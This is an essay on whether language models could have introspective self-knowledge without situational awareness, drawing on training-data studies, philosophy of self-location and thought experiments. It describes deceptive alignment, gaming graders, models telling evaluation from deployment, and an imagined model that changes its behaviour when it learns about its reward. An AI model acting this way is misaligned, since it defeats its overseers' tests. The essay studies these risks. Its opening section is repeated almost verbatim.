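# Whether introspective self-knowledge can be separated from situational awareness in AI

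## The two kinds of knowledge and why one might want only the first

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text and then, usually, trained further to act as an assistant. It can have two kinds of knowledge about itself. Introspective self-knowledge is knowledge of its own beliefs, uncertainty, reasoning and dispositions. Situational awareness is knowledge of its circumstances, meaning who trained it and how, and whether the current conversation is part of training, a test or ordinary use.

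Suppose a model has just told a user that the Danube flows through ten countries. The user could ask, "How sure are you of that answer?" or "Who trained you, and is this a test?" Today's assistants can respond to both. It is much less clear whether a model could answer the first question well and have no answer at all to the second.

Separability is the possibility of high introspective self-knowledge with low situational awareness, and the term has weaker and stronger senses. Separability in concept requires only that the description of such a model makes sense. Separability in training requires that some combination of data and objective would produce one. Separability that lasts in use also requires that the model does not work out its situation once people start talking to it.

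### How a model is made, and when it learns what it is

Developers build a model in two phases, as *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) describes. In pretraining, the network goes through hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens (word-sized pieces of text) from books, code and web pages, and learns to predict the next one. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it gets. It may follow a question with another question, because questions often come one after another in the documents it learned from.

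Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It normally starts with supervised fine-tuning, which continues next-token prediction on a far smaller set of dialogues in which an assistant answers well. In the next stage, preference training, people compare two answers and the developers adjust the model toward the kind that people prefer. They use either a second network that predicts people's choices (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) or the pairs of answers directly. Post-training uses far less data than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), went through 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining and about 45 billion in post-training.

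By the end of pretraining, a model has usually seen plenty of text about AI but little that identifies the model itself as an AI. Šekrst traced this in a small version of OLMo 2, an earlier Ai2 model whose intermediate stages are public. The phrase "as an AI language model" appeared 0.28 times per billion tokens in a close stand-in for the pretraining text and about 2,664 times per billion in the fine-tuning dialogues. The model referred to itself as an AI in 1.8% of sampled continuations at the end of pretraining and in 31.1% after supervised fine-tuning. Of all such references it produced across pretraining, 74% came when the prompt asked for a story about a chatbot. The models studied had around a billion parameters, and much larger ones may behave differently.

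Giving a model an identity takes very little data. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Chunky Post-Training* that Tülu 3, another Ai2 model, learned its identity from 220 prompts in a post-training set of 940,000. It overgeneralized, and sometimes credits Ai2 with other companies' models. Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) lists "model identity" among the subjects of its fine-tuning data, along with mathematics and coding.

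The training phases are also less distinct than they used to be. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a middle stage of 100 billion tokens, about 1% of which are assistant dialogues reused from Tülu 3. Anthropic has trained models on generated documents that look like ordinary pretraining text but discuss the principles it wrote for Claude. So a developer who wanted a model ignorant of its situation could not just delete a few hundred prompts from the last stage.

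### Introspective self-knowledge

A model's report on itself must be both accurate and grounded to count as introspective self-knowledge, two conditions set out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026). An accurate report is true. A grounded report depends causally on the state it describes, so a different state would have led to a different report. Lindsey's example of an accurate but ungrounded report is a model calling itself "a transformer-based language model". The statement is true, but the model may make it only because it was trained to, without inspecting its architecture. Šekrst also requires this causal link and compares a report without it to a tape of someone saying that it is raining. A listener can't learn today's weather from the tape, even if the speaker was honest and right.

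A model's report can show neither kind of knowledge and still sound excellent. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and explain how it wrote it. The explanation had six steps, including reading the poem aloud several times, which the model could not do. Comșa and Shanahan attributed the explanation to mimicry of how human writers describe their work.

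Calibration is the most measurable part of the subject. It is the agreement between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. A perfectly calibrated model satisfies

P(answer is correct | stated confidence is p) = p

for every p, so that of all the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% are correct. Calibration is a kind of accuracy and does not guarantee grounding. A model could score well by learning which questions are hard for everybody, and never consult its own state at all. Researchers at Anthropic tried to tell these apart in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), which Daniel Kokotajlo quotes at length in *self awareness taxonomy and eval suite proposal*, a document from his time at OpenAI. They took two models with the same architecture and different pretraining data. Each model gave a higher probability of knowing the answer to questions it got right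 than to questions that the other got right, which general difficulty cannot explain. A follow-up was less tidy. The researchers trained each model to predict what each of the two knew. Starting from model B helped in predicting B's knowledge, while starting from model A gave no such advantage for A's.

The comparison between two models tests for privileged access, a model's ability to learn something about itself more reliably or with less effort than an outside observer with comparable resources could. Researchers disagree about whether introspection requires privileged access. Comșa and Shanahan think it doesn't. On their "lightweight" definition, a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the state to the report. Their example of a report that qualifies concerns sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's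 choice of words is. The model cannot read the setting, but it can look back at its own text, notice whether it is staid or wild, and infer whether the temperature is low or high. An accurate report made this way meets the definition because the temperature affected the text from which the model inferred it.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, reply that an outsider could do the same. They imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can now correctly report a fever, and the fever caused the report, but this isn't what people mean by introspection. They propose that introspection is a process that yields information about a system's internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

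They also reran the temperature case on four models from OpenAI and Google. Each model wrote a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence at temperatures from 0 to 2 and then judged whether its temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. A different model shown the same prompt and sentence guessed the temperature as well as the model that wrote the sentence, and neither did better than chance.

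*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that privileged access is necessary for introspection but not sufficient, because everything a model does runs on its hidden states. A model also reads those states when it labels a film review as positive, which nobody calls introspection. The paper therefore also requires the model to form a representation *about* the state, such as "I produced that answer by guessing". Lindsey's definition includes a similar requirement and adds that the state's influence on the report must not pass through the model's own output.

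This choice of definition matters a good deal to whether introspective self-knowledge can be separated from situational awareness. A model that infers its temperature from its prose needs to know how language models write at different temperatures, and Comșa and Shanahan suppose that it learned this from training text about such models. If this inference counts as introspection, then some introspection depends on facts about AI, and separation looks harder. It seems better to require that self-knowledge come from the model's own states and not from its output, which excludes this case. Privileged access is then most useful as evidence that a report came from those states, and need not be part of the definition.

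Researchers disagree about how much introspective self-knowledge present models have. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the results mixed. In one experiment it cites, a model fine-tuned to predict its own behaviour did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In another, models' judgments about grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies, meaning their tendencies to respond one way or another. Singh and colleagues re-examined two other popular kinds of experiment and judged the evidence insufficient.

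### Situational awareness

*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2023) gives the most precise definition of situational awareness, with three conditions. The model must know how developers train, test and deploy models like itself, in about as much technical detail as a human engineer would. It must be able to recognise which of those stages it is in, whenever the inputs allow anyone to tell. And it must take this knowledge to be about itself, so that it acts on it; philosophers call this last element self-location. Facts about a model's training, developers, architecture and deployment can be called situational facts whether or not the model connects them with itself, but situational awareness requires the model both to know them and to make that connection.

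In 2023, Berglund and colleagues thought that base models of GPT-3's level could not tell which stage they were in or locate themselves. Some models can now distinguish evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

Some authors treat introspection as part of situational awareness. Kokotajlo's document distinguishes knowledge of facts about oneself, self-location and introspection, and he has since said that he would count all three as situational awareness. *The Reasoning Trap* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) divides situational awareness into five levels, from a system recognising that it is an AI to predicting its own behaviour and modelling the limits of its own reasoning. Under definitions like these, the two can't be separated, but only because anything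 that introspects well is situationally aware by stipulation. The substantive question would then be whether a system could have the abilities of the top level without those of the middle levels.

Some reviews draw the line elsewhere. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Awareness*, separate metacognition (monitoring and regulating one's own thinking) from situational awareness, and *AwarenessBench* (2026) builds its tests on their scheme. But that scheme also has a category of "self-awareness" that combines knowledge of a system's identity with knowledge of its limits. The question of separability depends on distinguishing these two, which have different origins. A model can only learn that it is a product of Ai2 from text or by inference from clues, but its knowledge that it is unsure about the Danube ought to come from its own state.

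Mixing the two also makes measurements unreliable. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) argues that studies of situational awareness fail to distinguish between calibration, memorisation, consistent behaviour and true self-modelling. For example, a model that recognises a public benchmark may only have memorised it.

### Why one might want one without the other

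One reason to want only introspection is safety. A model that reports its confidence and reasoning truthfully is useful to the people who oversee it. Song and colleagues point out that real introspection would let overseers bypass external evaluators, and Lindsey expects grounded answers to make a model's behaviour more transparent to users. But a model with bad aims would need situational awareness to cheat, which Berglund and colleagues say it could do in two ways. It could use what it knows about a test to exploit the test's flaws, for instance by writing answers that convince the human graders instead of answers that are true. Or it could behave well until the evaluation ends and then stop, which is known as deceptive alignment. Both require the model to know that tests and graders exist and to recognise when it is being tested. A model with introspection but no situational awareness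 would be candid about its mind and poorly equipped to game its training.

This assumes that introspection is harmless on its own, which is not settled. Lindsey speculates that it might make deception and scheming easier. Kokotajlo wonders whether a deceiver might instead be better off not knowing its own true goals, particularly if its overseers have tools that can read its internal states. I find it hard to see how introspection alone would help a model deceive much if it did not know there was anyone to deceive, but it could well make a situationally aware model more dangerous.

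## The two kinds of knowledge and why one might want only the first

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text and then, usually, trained further to act as an assistant. It can have two kinds of knowledge about itself. Introspective self-knowledge is knowledge of its own beliefs, uncertainty, reasoning and dispositions. Situational awareness is knowledge of its circumstances, including who trained it and how, and whether the current conversation is part of training, a test or ordinary use.

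Suppose a model has just told a user that the Danube flows through ten countries. The user could then ask, "How sure are you of that answer?" or "Who trained you, and is this a test?" Today's assistants can respond to both questions. It is much less clear whether a model could answer the first well and have no answer at all to the second.

Separability is the possibility of a model having high introspective self-knowledge but low situational awareness. The term has three senses, each stronger than the last. Separability in concept requires only that the description of such a model makes sense. Separability in training requires that some combination of data and objective would produce one. Separability that lasts in use also requires that the model does not work out its situation once people start talking to it.

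### How developers make a model, and when it learns what it is

*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) describes how developers build a model in two phases. In the first, pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token (a word-sized piece of text) from hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens of books, code and web pages. The resulting base model continues whatever text it gets. It may continue a question with another question, because questions often follow one another in the documents it learned from.

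Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It normally starts with supervised fine-tuning, which is more next-token prediction, but on a far smaller set of dialogues in which an assistant answers well. People then compare pairs of answers, and developers adjust the model toward the kind of answer people prefer, either through a second network that predicts people's choices (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) or directly from the pairs. Post-training uses far less data than pretraining. Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), was trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining and about 45 billion in post-training, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026).

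By the end of pretraining, a model has usually seen plenty of text about AI but little text that identifies the model itself as an AI. Šekrst traced this in a small version of OLMo 2, an earlier Ai2 model whose intermediate stages are public. The phrase "as an AI language model" appeared 0.28 times per billion tokens in a close stand-in for the pretraining text and about 2,664 times per billion in the fine-tuning dialogues. The share of sampled continuations in which the model spoke of itself as an AI rose accordingly, from 1.8% at the end of pretraining to 31.1% after supervised fine-tuning. Of the continuations like this produced across pretraining, 74% came from prompts that asked for a story about a chatbot. These models had around a billion parameters, and much larger ones may behave differently.

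Very little data is enough to give a model an identity. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that Tülu 3, another Ai2 model, learned its identity from 220 prompts in a post-training set of 940,000. The model overgeneralized and sometimes attributes other companies' models to Ai2. Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) lists "model identity" among the subjects of its fine-tuning data, along with mathematics and coding.

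The training phases are also less distinct than they were. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a middle stage of 100 billion tokens, about 1% of which come from Tülu 3 assistant dialogues. Anthropic has trained models on generated documents that look like ordinary pretraining text but discuss the principles it wrote for its Claude models. A developer who wanted a model ignorant of its situation would therefore have to do more than delete a few hundred prompts from the last stage.

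### Introspective self-knowledge

A model's report on itself must be both accurate and grounded to count as introspective self-knowledge. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets out both conditions. An accurate report is true, and a grounded report depends causally on the state it describes, so a different state would have led to a different report. Lindsey's example of accuracy without grounding is a model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model". The statement is true, but the model may make it only because it was trained to, without inspecting its own architecture. Šekrst asks for the same causal link and compares a report that lacks it to a tape of someone saying that it is raining. A listener can't learn today's weather from the tape, even if the speaker was honest and right when it was recorded.

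Reports can fail on both counts and still sound excellent. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe how it wrote it. The model's six-step account included reading the poem aloud several times, which it could not do. They attributed this to mimicry of how human writers describe their work.

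Calibration is the most measurable part of the subject. It is the agreement between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. A perfectly calibrated model satisfies

P(answer is correct | stated confidence is p) = p

for every p, so that of all the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% are correct. Calibration is a kind of accuracy and does not guarantee grounding. A model could score well by learning which questions are hard for everybody, and never draw on its own state at all. Researchers at Anthropic tried to tell these apart in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), which Daniel Kokotajlo quotes at length in *self awareness taxonomy and eval suite proposal*, a document from his time at OpenAI. They took two models with the same architecture and different pretraining data. Each model gave a higher probability of knowing the answer to questions it got right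 than to questions that the other got right, which general difficulty alone would not explain. A follow-up was less tidy. The researchers trained each model to predict what each of the two knew. Starting from model B seemed to help in predicting B's knowledge, while starting from model A gave no such advantage for A's.

The comparison between two models tests for privileged access, a model's ability to learn something about itself more reliably or easily than an outside observer with comparable resources could. Researchers disagree about whether introspection requires privileged access. Comșa and Shanahan think it doesn't. On their "lightweight" definition, a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the state to the report. Their favourable example is a model reporting its sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random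 its choice of words is. The model cannot read the setting, but it can look back at its own text, notice that the text is staid or wild, and infer that the temperature is low or high. An accurate report reached this way qualifies because the temperature affected the text on which the model based its report.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) reply in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that an outsider could do the same. They imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can then correctly report a fever, and the fever caused the report, but this isn't what anyone means by introspection. The paper proposes that introspection is a process that gives information about a system's internal states more reliably than any process available to a third party that uses the same amount of computation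 or less.

They also reran the temperature case on four models from OpenAI and Google. Each model wrote a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence at settings from 0 to 2 and then judged whether its temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. A different model shown the same prompt and sentence guessed the temperature as well as the model that wrote the sentence, and neither did better than chance.

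Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that privileged access is necessary but not sufficient for introspection, because everything a model does depends on its hidden states. A model uses these states even when it labels a film review as positive, and nobody calls that introspection. They would also require the model to form a representation *about* the state, such as "I produced that answer by guessing". Lindsey's definition includes a similar requirement, and adds that the state's influence on the report must not pass through the model's own output.

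This choice matters a good deal for separability. A model that infers its temperature from its prose needs to know how language models write at different temperatures, and Comșa and Shanahan suppose that it learns this from training text about such models. If that is introspection, then some introspection depends on knowing facts about AI, and separation looks harder. The case no longer counts if self-knowledge must come from the model's own states rather than its output, which seems the better rule. Privileged access is then most useful as evidence that a report came from those states, and need not be part of the definition.

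Researchers disagree about how much introspective self-knowledge current models have. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the results mixed. In one experiment it cites, a fine-tuned model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In another, models' judgments about grammar tracked their own internal probabilities no better than they tracked those of other models. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models do have privileged access to their own policies, meaning their tendencies to respond one way or another. Singh and colleagues re-examined two other prominent kinds of experiment and judged the evidence insufficient.

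### Situational awareness

*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2023) gives a precise definition of situational awareness with three conditions. The model knows in technical detail how developers train, test and deploy models like itself, about as well as a human engineer would. It can recognise which of those stages it is in, wherever the inputs allow anyone to tell. It also takes this knowledge to be about itself, which philosophers call self-location, and so acts on it. Facts about a model's training, developers, architecture and deployment are situational facts whether or not the model connects them with itself, but situational awareness requires the model to both know these facts and make that connection.

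In 2023, Berglund and colleagues thought that base models at GPT-3's level could not tell which stage they were in or locate themselves. Some models can now distinguish evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

Some definitions of situational awareness include introspection. Kokotajlo distinguishes introspection from self-location and from knowledge of facts about oneself, but writes that he would now probably call all three together situational awareness. *The Reasoning Trap* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) divides situational awareness into five levels, from a system recognising that it is an AI to a system predicting its own behaviour and modelling the limits of its own reasoning. Under such definitions, any system that introspects well is situationally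 aware by stipulation, so the two cannot be separated. This leaves open the substantive question of whether a system could have the abilities of the top level without those in the middle.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Awareness*, make a different distinction. They separate metacognition (monitoring and regulating one's own thinking) from situational awareness, and *AwarenessBench* (2026) adopts their scheme. But the scheme also has a "self-awareness" category, which combines a system's knowledge of its identity with its knowledge of its own limits. To judge separability, we need to distinguish these two, because they have different origins. A model can learn that it is a product of Ai2 only from text or by inference from clues, whereas its uncertainty about the Danube is a state of the model itself.

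Confusing the two kinds of knowledge also makes measurements unreliable. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) criticises studies of situational awareness for failing to distinguish between calibration, memorisation, consistent behaviour and true self-modelling. For example, a model that recognises a public benchmark may only have memorised it.

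### Why one might want one without the other

One reason to want only introspection is safety. A model that reports its confidence and reasoning truthfully is useful to the people who oversee it. Song and colleagues point out that real introspection would let overseers bypass external evaluators, and Lindsey expects grounded answers to make a model's behaviour more transparent to users. A model with bad aims, by contrast, would need situational awareness to cheat. Berglund and colleagues describe two ways it could do so. It could exploit flaws in a test, for instance by writing answers that convince the human graders instead of answers that are true. Or it could behave well until the evaluation ends and then stop, which is known as deceptive alignment. Both require the model to know that tests and graders exist and to recognise when it is being tested. A model with good introspection but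 no situational facts would report truthfully on its own mind and be badly equipped to game its training.

This assumes that introspection is harmless on its own, which nobody has settled. Lindsey speculates that it might make deception and scheming easier. Conversely, Kokotajlo wonders whether a deceiver may be better off not knowing its own true goals, particularly if its overseers can read its internal states. Introspection probably would not help a model deceive much if the model did not know there was anyone to deceive, but it could well make a situationally aware model more dangerous.

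The other motive is to make a model's reports on itself better evidence. Lindsey calls the many demonstrations of introspection in training data a "playbook" for acting like an introspective agent, and Šekrst's results suggest that the resulting statements can be weak evidence. The finished OLMo 2 model answered no 23 times out of 25 when asked whether it was conscious, but yes 19 times out of 25 when told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly. Šekrst traces the wording of the denials to the post-training dialogues and concludes that the denials are no better as evidence than the assertions. One attraction of proposals to filter text about AI out of training data is that a model's accurate reports on itself could not then be copies of such text.

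The gain is smaller than it looks, because a model could still copy everything that humans have written about their own minds. When asked for a diary entry as itself, the same OLMo 2 model described a human life 24 times in 25, with walks by a river and birdsong in the morning. The elephant poem is another example of this copying. Filtering would help most with reports on states that have no human counterpart, such as sampling temperature, which Comșa and Shanahan chose for that reason.

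Others, however, see ignorance itself as a hazard. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) trace most foreseeable failures to bad values, lack of wisdom, or models' limited knowledge of themselves, the world and the context of their deployment. They want Claude to understand its situation well enough to work out for itself any rule they might have given it. A model that does not know whether it can browse the web or remember yesterday's conversation also cannot tell users, who need to know. Developers evidently agree. Šekrst counts about 1,490 occurrences of "I don't have access" per billion tokens in OLMo 2's preference data, compared with about 100 in the pretraining text.

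A model without situational awareness is also less able to be candid with users. If asked "Who trained you, and is this a test?", it can honestly say only that it does not know, which leaves the user without the facts. A model that introspects well should be able to say this, since knowing what one does not know is introspective self-knowledge, but existing models often answer falsely instead. When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to estimate its sampling temperature, it usually denied having one.

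These motives apply at different times, which leaves some room for compromise. Gaming is a worry during training and testing, while the disadvantage to users arises only after deployment. A developer could in principle withhold the situational facts until training and testing were over, then supply them in the instructions that open each conversation. This would require the two kinds of knowledge to be separable only in training. But the developer would have tested the model without the situational knowledge it would have when deployed.

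## Imagined and real minds that have one without the other

We can test whether introspection needs situational awareness by looking for a mind that has the first and lacks the second. Philosophers have imagined several minds of roughly this kind, and psychologists have tested patients who come close. The imagined examples that best fit language models are in a proposal for testing self-awareness that Kokotajlo wrote at OpenAI in July 2022 and published in February 2024.

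### Facts, introspection and self-location

Kokotajlo divides self-awareness into three abilities. He calls the first "self-knowledge", which is misleading because he means knowledge of situational facts, such as the model's architecture and who is in charge of it. An outsider could know these just as well. The second is introspection, or direct access to such things as whether the model knows the answer to a question, what it is planning and how it would react in some situation. The third is self-location, the ability to connect what the model knows about a system with a certain name to its own predictions and actions.

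He compares the connection to a bridge. If a self-locating model believes that the named system will see a certain text next, it predicts that text, and if it believes that the named system should take a certain action, it takes that action. Its beliefs about what the named system has recently experienced also match its own recent experience. Learning that some other model should take an action doesn't lead it to take that action itself.

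In one of his proposed tests, a developer promises that if anyone asks for privacy, it will replace their personal details with "redacted for privacy" in its next model's training text. That text includes an interview about the policy and a forum post by someone who made the request. A model with only the facts could answer questions about the policy, but a self-locating model would also start to predict "redacted for privacy" after that person's name and the words "and I live in", because it would take the policy to apply to the text it was predicting.

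Kokotajlo tried a cruder test on text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time. He told it that someone had added a word after "Queensland" in a passage about New South Wales, and that the word was "Human" if the reader was a person and "LLM" if it was a language model in training. The model inserted both words, in the wrong place. He was unsure how much this proved, since the prompt was untrue and the passage was not training text.

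Some of his ideas influenced the Situational Awareness Dataset, a benchmark of over 13,000 questions presented in *Me, Myself, and AI*. The benchmark treats a model's knowledge of itself and of its circumstances as one thing, so its total score combines questions that ask a model to predict its own behaviour with questions about whether a prompt comes from an internal evaluation or from real use. A model that is good only at the first kind of question could get the same total as a model that is good only at the second. Only the scores on separate tasks can therefore help show whether the two kinds of knowledge are separable.

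### What self-location adds to the facts

Self-location has an older literature in philosophy. Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket to find the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised he was that shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and straightened the sack only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". If "I" is replaced with a name or description, the belief no longer explains by itself why he stopped. "John Perry is making a mess" explains it only if he also believed he was John Perry. If he had seen himself in a mirror without recognising himself and thought "*he* is making a mess", he would have pushed his cart faster to catch up with that shopper.

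A person can lack this kind of belief however much else they know. In *Frege on Demonstratives*, Perry (1977) imagines an amnesiac, Rudolf Lingens, who is lost in the Stanford library and reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library. He still doesn't know who or where he is until he is ready to say that he is Rudolf Lingens and that this place is aisle five, floor six. Perry thinks the difference matters because it governs how people act. Two people who each think "a bear is about to attack me" both curl up and keep still. If both think that the bear is about to attack the first of them, the first curls up and the second runs for help.

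Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, imagines two gods who live in the same world and know exactly which world it is. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Lewis takes a proposition to be a set of possible worlds, so believing one places the believer in a world where it is true but leaves open which inhabitant of that world they are. Each god therefore knows every true proposition and still doesn't know which of the two gods he is. To know that, he would have to ascribe to himself a property, which Lewis takes to be a set of possible beings, such as living on the tallest mountain.

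A language model could be in much the same position as Lingens. Its training text might include news stories, technical reports and test results about itself. It could answer questions about them correctly without recognizing that it is the system they describe, and without the information affecting what it does. Learning more facts about its situation would not be enough to fix this.

Lewis also explains how Lingens could work out who he is. Lingens already believes, without help from any book, that he is in a certain perceptual situation, with certain things in front of him. If the books convince him that exactly one person is in that situation, and that this person is Rudolf Lingens, he can conclude that he is Lingens. *Prefrontally mediated inhibition of memory systems in dissociative amnesia* describes a similar case, in which a 27-year-old man woke one morning not knowing who or where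 he was. He learned his name and profession from the ID card in his wallet, but only because he took the wallet to be his own. A model might find similar clues in its prompts or in its own abilities.

### Knowing that one is unsure without knowing who one is

Before he finds the answer, Lingens knows a good deal about himself, such as whether he is tired or confused. Perry (2023) builds an example around this kind of knowledge in *On Knowing Who I Am*. A soldier, Elwood Fritchey, loses his memory and his dog tags in a battle and ends up in a military hospital. The staff give him a list of the soldiers who fought, with a few facts about each, and he can't tell which one he is. Then a nurse brings food and he says, "Good, I am hungry." He knows who is hungry and whose mouth the food should go into. It would be absurd for the nurse to object that he can't know he is hungry because he doesn't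 know who he is.

Perry calls this primitive self-knowledge. It comes from ways of knowing, including introspection, by which a creature normally learns about itself. He contrasts it with "self-attached" knowledge, which people learn as they would learn about anybody, for instance from a notice board, and then connect with themselves because they know their own names. Elwood can read on the list that Elwood Fritchey was born in Broken Bow, Nebraska. He then knows a fact about himself without realising that it is about him.

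"I am unsure of this" works like "I am hungry". If a model's report of doubt comes from its own state of doubt, "I" refers to whichever system is making the report, and the report is true if that system is unsure. The model doesn't have to pick itself out from a list of models, have a name for itself, or believe anything about who built it. This is the main reason to think that introspective self-knowledge and situational awareness are conceptually separable.

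For Lewis, however, "I am unsure" would already be a self-locating belief, because it distinguishes some inhabitants of a world from others. In that thin sense, introspection requires self-location. But situational awareness also requires believing that one is a particular system one knows from descriptions. Elwood has self-location in the thin sense but has not formed this further belief.

The further step also comes in degrees. Perry argues that people know who they are relative to some set of individuals. Elwood can tell himself apart from the nurse but not from the other soldiers on the list, and Perry can find himself in the Palo Alto phone book but not in a list of university ID numbers. A model might likewise know that it is the assistant in a conversation rather than the user, but not know which of the world's assistants it is.

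Fluent use of the word "I" doesn't show whether a mind has introspective self-knowledge or situational awareness. Kokotajlo points out that a model could treat "I" and its own name as equivalent words and still not self-locate. Perry attributes primitive self-knowledge to newborns and even snails, which have no words.

### Three imagined systems

Kokotajlo invented three systems, each of which has two of his abilities to a high degree and almost entirely lacks the third.

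OracleBot has situational facts and introspection but no self-location. It is a huge text predictor trained on text about many language models, including OracleBot. Its training data also includes papers that use interpretability tools, which read a network's internal states, to show what various models believe or plan. OracleBot learns to predict what the tools will find, and becomes especially accurate about OracleBot because it has developed direct connections to the states the tools measure. Yet it has no concept of itself, and Kokotajlo compares its mind to a detailed map with no "you are here" marker.

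Since situational awareness requires self-location, OracleBot is strictly a case of introspection without situational awareness, though an odd one. Unlike Elwood, who knows his states in the first person but can't attach a name to them, OracleBot knows its states only as those of a system called OracleBot and can't tell that they are its own. If a user asked "How sure are you?", nothing would lead it to consult what it knows about OracleBot's confidence. Its reports could be accurate and grounded, but it would give them only when asked about a system called OracleBot. It also has every situational fact that a schemer would need, and lacks only the knowledge that those facts are about itself.

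HelperBot knows facts about HelperBot and knows that it is HelperBot, but it does not introspect. Its developers fine-tuned it for short, boring tasks such as buying flights and editing documents. It already knew a lot about HelperBot from its training text, and training reinforced the strategy "do what HelperBot should do" because it was easy and effective. The tasks were simple enough that it never had to keep track of its own thinking. Current assistants resemble HelperBot when they name their developer correctly but give a false account of how they wrote a poem. HelperBot is evidence only that situational awareness does not require introspection.

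GamerFriend, which has introspection and self-location but few facts, matters most here. It learned to play video games while chatting with human players, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. Its creators removed facts about neural nets, language models and reward functions from its training data, and kept it ignorant of the company that made it and the state of AI. It doesn't really understand what a computer is, and it thinks "IRL" (in real life) is just another game world.

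### Whether GamerFriend is as ignorant as it looks

Two details in Kokotajlo's description fit badly with this ignorance. The first is how GamerFriend responds to news about its reward function, the rule that scores its behaviour in training. The company announces that it has adjusted the rule to encourage longer conversations, a player mentions this during a game, and GamerFriend immediately becomes chattier. To react this way, it must understand that it has a reward function and that the news applies to it. This is a dangerous kind of situational awareness, because a model that changes its behaviour when it hears what its graders want is already close to gaming its training. Kokotajlo claims only that GamerFriend scores low on facts and understands the mechanics of training no better than the average human, but a single fact about training can matter more than many facts about architecture.

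The second detail is that GamerFriend's introspection comes from learning to distinguish what is true from what it must say to get reward. It learned this because its users, and even its developers, dislike hearing some of what it believes. It has therefore formed views about its developers and their preferences, which are also facts about its situation.

Suppose GamerFriend lacked the first trait, so that news about its reward function meant nothing to it and had no effect on it. It could still have abilities that don't involve knowing about its training. It could locate itself within the game, and reload if a player said its character was out of ammunition. It could also know its own aims, since Kokotajlo separately argues that it would learn to sense what it is trying to do because this helps it play. Knowing how confident it is could help in the same way. When a teammate asks whether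 an enemy is behind a door, "probably, but I only heard footsteps" is more helpful than a confident guess.

The second trait is harder to remove, because reinforcement learning pushes a model toward whatever statements earn reward. But a model can have a tendency without knowing where it came from. A person brought up never to mention money at dinner may notice that they are avoiding the subject without knowing how they acquired the habit. Similarly, GamerFriend could notice that it believes one thing and is about to say another, and know only that players don't like to hear what it believes, which is a fact about players that it could have learned from their replies.

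A GamerFriend without either trait is coherent, but it would still have some situational awareness. A system could hardly hold a conversation without representing that someone is talking to it and that its answers affect what that person does next, and these are, loosely, facts about its deployment. For a conversational model, separability therefore has to mean low situational awareness rather than none.

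A model's mistakes about its situation would affect some of its reports about itself. In *Frege on Demonstratives*, Perry imagines a slightly crazy man, Heimson, who believes he is David Hume. Heimson is wrong when he thinks "I wrote the *Treatise*", but he would presumably be right if he thought "I am hungry". A model that took itself for a character in a game world, or for a human, would be in a similar position. It could correctly report that it was in doubt, but might wrongly explain that it reached an answer by listening at a door or reading a poem aloud.

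### Patients who know their traits but not their past

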